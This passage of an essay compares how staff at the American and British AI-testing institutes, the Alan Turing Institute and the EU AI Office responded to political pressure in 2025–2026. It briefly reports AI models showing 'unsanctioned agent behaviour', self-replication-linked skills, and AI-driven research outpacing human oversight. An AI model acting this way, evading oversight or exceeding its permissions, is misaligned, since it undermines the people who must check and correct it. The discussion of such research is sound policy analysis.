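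Leaders could have asked for this change, since the new mandate included measuring Chinese models against American ones. Staff could also have suggested it, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them without needing the company's permission or having to protect its secrets. Finding a dangerous weakness in a Chinese model also serves the institute's founding purpose, so this work didn't force anyone to choose between that purpose and the new mandate.

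### Two directors in three months

Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was due to take over the institute in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, likewise reports that the White House asked him to resign within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, adds that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

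The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department decided to appoint Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

Both accounts could be right about the timing, since many new employees are still completing paperwork on their fourth day. They differ on who made the decision and why. It seems more likely that the White House gave an instruction than that Commerce suddenly changed its mind, since Commerce had chosen Burns and presumably knew his background. The White House also had a motive, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

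On either account, leaders removed Burns, and they seem to have objected to his former employer, Anthropic. His removal doesn't show that they wanted less testing. When the department announced Fall's appointment, it said he would help America lead the world in evaluating advanced models. Testers who had also worked at Anthropic might reasonably have felt less secure afterwards, but none of these reports describes how staff reacted.

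Fall, an experienced science administrator, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He left the post after about three months. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news of his resignation on 20 July, called his departure abrupt. A Commerce official replied that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

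The department's statement in April had called Fall "the next Director", and the passage Mitchell quotes does not mention a temporary appointment. But Raman took office only on 30 June, so if he had spent several weeks looking at candidates by 20 July, he must have started almost as soon as he arrived. The department may therefore have been less surprised by the resignation than the press was. Fall might have left over the publication order, but there is no public evidence that he did.

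The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. When the Associated Press reported on the institute on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later, Raman was still doing the director's job as well as his own.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to Budd's letter, the order required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

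A week later, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the executive order into effect. White House officials had already told the institute to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. (Transformer attributes the removal to the Commerce Department, which may have carried out the White House's instruction.)

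The administration could defend the halt as a way to protect sensitive findings. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks, and a detailed public assessment of such a model might help attackers. The halt was also supposed to be temporary. Critics suspect suppression, and some told the Associated Press they feared that closer White House control would lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. A national-security memo published the same week as the executive order mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the institute.

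Officials quoted in the Journal suggested rivalry within the administration as a third explanation. Some thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that the executive order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. OpenAI, which would have benefited from suppression, was urging the administration to give the institute more resources and responsibilities. The White House also asked to nearly triple the institute's appropriation, which is hard to explain if leaders wanted to get rid of it.

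These explanations imply different exceptions to the halt:

- Leaders who wanted to protect secrets would withhold cyber findings but let harmless reports through after a review.
- Leaders who wanted to spare American companies would allow reports on Chinese models.
- Leaders caught in a dispute over who controlled testing might stop everything until somebody won.

At least one assessment, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, appeared on NIST's website afterwards. This fits the second explanation best, though it also fits the first if the report contained nothing sensitive. The chemistry test the institute built with Scale AI also became public after the second renaming. Leaders determined to protect AI companies would not have wanted its unflattering results published, but Scale published them, and officials may have had less control over a private partner than over their own staff.

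The institute seems to have stopped regularly releasing its own assessments, especially of American models. The Associated Press report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore a little too broad.

Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, seventeen days after the Journal's report. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, so it may be referring to a later inquiry. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied Lutnick, although the institute is in Lutnick's department. Budd supported a role for the NSA and asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued in part that its reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, a reason the administration could accept without returning to the institute's founding purpose.

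### A safety decision made elsewhere

In the same week as the Journal's report, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic over the safety of an AI model. The controls led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its point of contact. Bessent did not oversee any AI testing.

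According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. But the institute's evaluations appear to have had little influence on the outcome. Transformer describes a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials while Bessent and the chief of staff pressed to make Anthropic's models available again.

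Outsiders can't be sure how much the tests mattered, because the decision would have looked the same if the institute had privately confirmed Amazon's concerns. By July, the institute was also reportedly going to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was developing. Still, the June decision shows that an administration can take a danger seriously without relying on the government body created to measure it.

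### Closer to the White House

By October, the institute had been renamed a second time, though the change may have had little to do with the institute itself. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump had told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* adds that this applied to official documents. A body with "AI" in its name would therefore have needed a new one whatever the president thought of its work.

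On 12 October, CNA carried The Information's report of a plan for three unnamed senior institute officials to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report also said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. If so, the June order came from someone who already shared control of the institute at Lutnick's invitation. That makes it look less like an outsider's intervention, although the Journal found officials who were upset about Cairncross's growing influence.

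By 8 November, sources had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, a looser arrangement than the reported plan. It is unclear whether anyone had physically moved.

The events of June give some support to the argument that the officials would gain influence. The institute was too far from the people making the decision, and a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the institute's leaders should be closer to the decision-making. A senior tester who could speak directly to the president's science adviser might have done more good that week than one who could reach only the head of NIST.

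One of the two proposed supervisors had helped to stop the institute's reports in June, which also supports the argument that the institute would lose independence. If he later disliked a finding, the official who brought it to him would have no separate chain of command to turn to. Moving three senior people would give the junior testers left behind colleagues close to power, but it could also take away the managers who protected their work within NIST.

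The arrangement changed again later in November, when Cairncross left. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times, quotes a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. Axios' sources, cited in The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House*, said that Cairncross himself didn't want to serve another two years. Kirsten Davies, previously the Defense Department's chief information officer, succeeded him. It is unclear whether she will keep the publication order.

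Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was by then leading Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy across the government. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew whether Clayton's role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models. In late 2026, institute staff who wanted to object to an instruction would first have had to find out who was responsible for it.

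### Who left and who stayed

Christiano is the best-known person who stayed. He joined in 2024 and, according to Transformer, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, after the planned layoffs, the first renaming, the loss of two directors and the start of the publication halt. He could presumably earn much more at an AI company, so staying suggests commitment to the mission, though the institute's unusual access to unreleased models and interesting technical problems could also explain his choice.

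The people named as having left were all directors. Kelly went to Anthropic, but it is not clear where Burns and Fall went. Burns did not choose to leave.

The Associated Press says that the institute "has experienced departures" but gives no names, dates or total. Without those details, the departures provide almost no evidence about the staff's commitment. If the institute had 30 staff who stayed for three years on average, about ten would leave every year for reasons unrelated to politics. Three departures within a month of the June order, all to lower-paid safety jobs, would be more informative than ten spread over the year.

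The people directing AI policy have also changed quickly. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led the White House's work on AI in 2025, both stepped down in 2026, and Cairncross followed. An official who disliked an instruction therefore had good reason to wait for the next supervisor.

### Bills to put the institute into law

In the last week of June, the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the institute's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers had wanted more, but House rules kept the bill within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST.

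A more ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorise $100 million, move the institute elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As of July, they hadn't introduced the bill, though Obernolte and Trahan had begun trying to pass parts of it separately. Most Democrats disliked how far the draft would override state AI laws.

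Neither proposal appears to have become law by the November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Codification has backers in both parties, so the effort could continue under Democratic control. But a new bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

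The elections may also protect the institute without a new law. By Lewis's estimates, divided government would roughly halve the institute's risk of closure, and a statute would halve it again. Those estimates cover only closure, and an institute that survives may still be unable to publish, although Democrats could hold hearings about the publication order.

### The four views against the record

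Several predictions of the first view, that a new institute has little means of resisting pressure, seem right. No joint protest by the institute's staff has become public, and most of the people who have complained are outsiders or anonymous. But the view also implies that a new institute will have few allies, and before its third birthday this one had the support of OpenAI, a Republican senator and House members from both parties. These allies had not got the order withdrawn by early November, so the institute may have won allies faster than expected, but ones who were too weak. OpenAI's support also carries the risk of co-optation that Selznick saw at the Tennessee Valley Authority.

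The institute faced heavier pressure in 2026 than in its first year, which fits the honeymoon account. This is weak evidence for that account, because two other changes could also explain the increase. By 2026 a different president had replaced the one who created the institute, and AI models had become much more dangerous.

If founding staff are the most committed, as the second view holds, more departures should follow a loss of mission work or discretion than a change of name. Testing this requires knowing when people left. Christiano's decision to stay fits this prediction, since the order left his team's tests in place, but he is one senior person with unusually good prospects elsewhere.

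The third view, that leaders can bypass committed staff, fits the leaders' actions best. They let testing continue while they stopped reports, changed the reporting line and made the most important decision of the year largely without the institute. Their openness fits the view less well. Newspapers reported Burns's removal and the publication order within days, so testers who cared about their influence had plenty of warning that they were losing it. Leaders also seem to have been competing with one another, and the institute may have lost some of its influence as a side effect of that competition.

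The fourth view, that officials should obey the government of the day, fits almost everything staff are known to have done. They kept testing when told to and stayed quiet in public. It is not publicly known whether they argued against the order in private, as Weber would have wanted.

Most of the events therefore fit more than one view:

| Event | Views it fits | Evidence that would help separate them |
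|---|---|---|
| No public joint protest by the institute's staff | Youth, leaders going round staff, obedience | Whether staff objected in private, and why they stopped |
| Testing continues after the June order | All four | What testers did when leaders cancelled a test they valued |
| Christiano stays until at least July 2026 | Founders' commitment, leaders going round staff, obedience | What job offers he turned down, and his reasons |
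| Officials restrict Mythos with little use of the institute's tests | Youth, leaders going round staff | Whether later decisions changed because of a test |
| Unnamed staff leave by November 2026 | All four | When they left, where they went and what they earned there |

The layoffs planned in February 2025 are not a good test of the second view because the testers' leaders threatened 497 other new NIST employees at the same time. A tester who left that month might have been defending the mission, or might have wanted to start looking for a job before the others did.

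## The British institute and its counterparts elsewhere

British ministers renamed their institute and narrowed its stated scope in February 2025, but they kept funding it and let it keep publishing. Its staff have since worked for leaders who wanted somewhat different tests, while American leaders stopped their staff's reports altogether. Two other European bodies have a different legal status, which may affect how their staff respond to political pressure. The Alan Turing Institute is a British charity whose staff openly opposed their managers, and the European Union's AI Office enforces a law.

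### What the new name removed

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In the government's announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change.

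Ten days later, Kyle (2025) described several changes in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because his department was addressing those through other programmes. He had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, including models that anyone can download.

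Some critics thought the government had stopped addressing the harms that AI was already causing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that ministers had explicitly excluded bias from the government institute's scope.

The critics were right that bias had been part of the institute's work. In February 2024 it described an experiment in which a model gave different career advice to teenagers from different social backgrounds. But bias doesn't seem to have been a main subject. The AI Security Institute's first published technical results, from tests in April 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Security wasn't new to the institute, since its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had put both safety and security in scope.

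| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology | Tested | Still tested |
| Loss of human control | Tests of autonomous systems | Tests of skills linked to self-replication, a report on oversight, larger research grants |
| Crime | No dedicated team | A team working with the Home Office |
| Influence on people | Part of the planned work on society | Studies of persuasion and emotional support |
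| Bias | Some experiments | Left to the parent department |

The institute's work on loss of human control appears to have grown after it changed its name. Its first-year review had already cited a 2024 Seoul summit agreement that listed evading human oversight among the abilities advanced models should not have without safeguards. The institute released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that these included skills a model would need to copy itself. In May 2026 the institute published a study on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

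The institute's grants changed in a similar way. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on systemic safety, or how society copes with widespread use of AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with individual grants of up to £1 million. Its partners in the fund included Canada's institute and Anthropic.

Kyle's letter suggests that he wanted staff to study loss of control. He told Onwurah that risks might come not only from malicious users "but from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore this. Staff who kept doing this work were therefore following his instructions, rather than protecting it from a minister who had lost interest.

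The change of name required little adjustment from testers who worked on biological weapons, but much more from anyone who had joined to study bias. If someone in the second group resigned, objected or kept studying bias under another heading, that would be better evidence of commitment than anything the biological weapons testers did.

In November 2024 Kyle said he would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. This could have protected staff from later ministers, but he did not carry it out. Almost two years later, the AI Security Institute still described itself on its home page as a directorate of the science department.

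### Money, recruits and changes at the top

The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, the year it was renamed, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At £66 million a year, that would last more than three and a half years. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, was promoting the institute to other countries by April 2026, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The November 2026 Budget set aside another £500 million for several purposes, including tests of advanced AI, but the government has not said how much the institute will get.

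British ministers provided more money but passed no statute, and they kept most of the safety tests, so committed testers had little reason to leave. This combination does little to help us choose between the first two views, which differ most when an institute becomes more secure but loses its safety tests.

The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute's own figure is somewhat higher, at over 100 technical staff plus other teams. Neither figure shows how many people have left. If all 100 were on two-year contracts and nobody renewed, 50 would leave every year, but the headcount would stay the same if the institute replaced them.

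Xander Davies, one of the employees in the article, is a 25-year-old American who leads a team that tries to break models' safeguards. After studying at Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute has attracted top technical people although it pays less than the private sector. So Davies may have made the kind of sacrifice that the definition of commitment requires. But it is unclear how much pay he gave up, and leading such a team at 25 is good for a career. He also made his choice while ministers supported the work, so it can't show what he would do if they stopped.

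Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, ran the institute at first. The former GCHQ official Adam Beaumont became interim director in September 2025. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had helped create the institute as AI adviser to Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it. An interim director is supposed to be replaced, so Beaumont's departure is not evidence of a dispute. De Zoete's appointment suggests that the Labour government was not trying to break with the institute's origins.

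Jade Leung helped establish the institute and became its chief technology officer. The Star's copy of the same New York Times article (2026) says she also advised Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. She should not be counted as having resigned in protest.

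Her two jobs gave the institute the direct access to political leaders that some people hope the American institute will gain by moving closer to the White House. The British institute kept publishing throughout, which suggests that an institute can be close to its political leaders and still report in public, at least when those leaders approve of what it reports.

### Models withheld by American companies

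The most serious threat to the institute's work in 2026 came from the White House, which reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico reported the request in September, as Kelly (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting the institute test it, a decision Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In April, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States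 with access to the original Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, answered that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. But some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times' reporting. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

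The institute wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic might have been annoyed with the institute, which had recently published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but annoyance with one organisation would not easily explain a restriction on every foreign one.

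The institute sent that letter to Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for an answer. The institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

This exchange is weak evidence of what the institute's staff wanted. British officials answer parliamentary committees on behalf of ministers, so they are unlikely to disagree with the government in a letter to a committee. The delay also began well before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and could have come from a heavy workload or from caution about dealing with MPs.

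Minval Politika's account contains a better clue, because it cites British officials who spoke of alarm inside the institute as well as in the rest of government. But the officials were describing other people's feelings, and a tester might be alarmed because she feared that a dangerous model would go unchecked, that the institute would lose standing, or that her own work would become less interesting.

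In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident that the tests would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

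Ministers and testers were on the same side of the dispute, since both wanted access to the models, so it is a poor test of whether staff will keep to a mission that their own leaders have dropped. But if the companies had continued to refuse, staff would have lost mission work, as they would if a minister had cancelled it, and jobs inside AI companies would have looked more attractive.

The institute depends on companies for access to their models, so its leaders might tone down an embarrassing finding to keep that access, and British ministers might want them to. The post about Mythos 5 suggests that they had not become that cautious by late summer 2026. Their next critical report on an American model will be better evidence of whether they soften findings, because they now know how easily they can lose access.

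### The warning that Downing Street published

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, a director of the institute, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter warning about the speed of AI development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times reported that they also said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

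Their main concern was that AI companies are using AI to build its successors. Inc. Russia, a business news site, gives a fuller account of their evidence:

- Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

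The directors argued that even partial automation could be dangerous. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check them, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn about new abilities late.

But the directors admitted they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, and many of their figures came from the companies' own estimates.

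The warning is close to what a committed founder of the institute would have wanted to tell a prime minister, but it was not a protest. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states that Burnham asked the institute to publish it. His office published its announcement at 3:14 on the afternoon of 30 November, when he was due before a committee of senior MPs, and posted the AI Security Institute's letter ten minutes later. Burnham quoted the letter to the committee and used it to support his plans for a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies.

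The letter is therefore both a warning from the institute's leaders and a publication arranged by the government. Directors wrote it, so it doesn't establish what the testers thought, although the directors presumably relied on the testers' research. The directors also faced no visible penalty for the letter, because the prime minister wanted the public to read it.

The letter is better evidence that the institute had influence. When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, which The Week quotes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By the end of November he was calling it a matter for his personal attention. The letter was only part of the reason. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. Tom Ough, a commentator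 whom The Week also cites, credits both the attack and the letter.

Burnham heeded the finding, whereas people who think leaders can get round committed staff would expect a prime minister to ignore it if it was inconvenient. But the finding also gave him a cause to lead on, so a warning that required him to delay a popular project or quarrel with an ally would be a harder test. It would also help to know what the directors told him in August, before he had shown much interest. If they pressed the same concern then, when he might have found it tiresome, they were giving the frank advice that Weber thought officials owed their leaders.

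### The staff revolt at the Alan Turing Institute

A group of universities and a public research council founded the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a charity in 2015. It is older than the AI Security Institute and studies a much wider range of subjects, including health and the environment, but it too depends heavily on public money. In 2024 the government agreed to give it £100 million over five years.

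In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking for the institute to concentrate on defence, national security and Britain's ability to develop its own technology. He wanted leaders whose experience suited the change and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. This was a much bigger change than the one he had made at the AI Security Institute, where most of the existing work already fitted the new name.

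In August, a group of staff at the Turing Institute complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the threat to the institute's funding could cause it to collapse, and accused its leaders of misusing public money, tolerating a toxic culture and failing to deliver on its mission. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down, and the institute moved toward the defence work Kyle had asked for.

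The staff revolt began before Kyle's letter, which suggests that staff were not defending the institute's original purpose against a minister. In December 2024, 93 employees signed a letter expressing no confidence in the institute's leadership, during a reorganisation that put many jobs at risk. The complaint of August 2025 was also mainly about managers. The staff and the minister seem to have largely agreed about who should run the institute.

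Some of those who complained may have been committed to research on health or the environment and angry at losing it. Others may have wanted to save their jobs or get rid of managers they distrusted. We can't tell from a complaint that combines all these grievances which of them mattered most to the people who made it.

The Turing Institute's legal status helps to explain why its staff objected so openly. Its employees aren't civil servants, so the Civil Service Code doesn't bind them. Its trustees have a legal duty to pursue the charity's purposes, and staff who think the trustees are failing in that duty can complain to a regulator outside the minister's department. A tester at the AI Security Institute, by contrast, couldn't report a lawful change of priorities as a breach of the code.

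The Turing Institute's charity status also limited what Kyle could do. He could set up a team at the AI Security Institute and instruct staff to test certain models, but at the Turing Institute he had to persuade the trustees, mainly through funding. This made the pressure more visible, since he had to put his demands in writing to an outside body, and staff could object to his letter once it became public.

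The charity's purposes gave staff little protection against a shift to defence work, because a charity set up to advance research in data science can do so by studying military data.

Other differences could explain the revolt just as well. The Turing Institute's staff were already facing redundancies, while ministers were expanding the AI Security Institute. Many of the Turing staff came from universities, where open argument with managers is common, and they had already written collectively in 2024 about a series of senior appointments that all went to men. People who have signed one letter together know whom to approach about another. This fits Stinchcombe's point that staff of a new organisation are strangers to one another, but the staff of a ten-year-old charity with secure funding and popular managers might also have stayed quiet.

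The best comparison would be a demand that the AI Security Institute give up most of its research, as Kyle asked parts of the Turing Institute to do. If its testers objected as openly as staff at the Turing Institute, which is a charity, their status as civil servants would seem to matter less than the size of the change.

### A European office with a law behind it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024. The AI Act, which became law later that year, gave the Commission powers over the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises those powers. It can demand information from companies and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

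The Act has already helped the AI Office keep to a timetable under pressure. In April 2025 the American government objected to the code of practice the office was overseeing, which advises companies on how to comply with the Act. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from August as planned. To postpone them, the Commission would have needed the European Parliament and national governments to change the law, whereas a British minister could have postponed a comparable duty of the AI Security Institute with one instruction.

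Commissioners decided to refuse a pause, and they had political reasons to defend a law they had spent years negotiating. AI Office staff who wanted to keep the timetable only had to do what both the Act and their superiors required, so the refusal doesn't show that they are more committed than British or American testers.

The Act also gives commissioners wide discretion to reject their staff's recommendations. The Act's powers belong to the Commission, and the office is part of one of the Commission's ordinary departments. If an evaluator recommends a fine, her superiors can decide not to impose one because the evidence is weak or because they want to avoid a trade dispute.

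The Act does let a panel of independent scientists formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. An evaluator whose superiors have ignored her can't count on the panel to take up her concern, especially if her evidence is confidential. But the panel may reach the same conclusion from other evidence, and then the Commission would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned it.

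A legal right to test models might have helped Britain in September 2026, but less than one might expect. The EU's rules apply to models placed on the European market. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States, so even a regulator with the AI Office's powers could have struggled to demand access. When American export controls cut off foreign users in June, the Commission had to rely on diplomacy, warning that such measures should not discriminate against partners.
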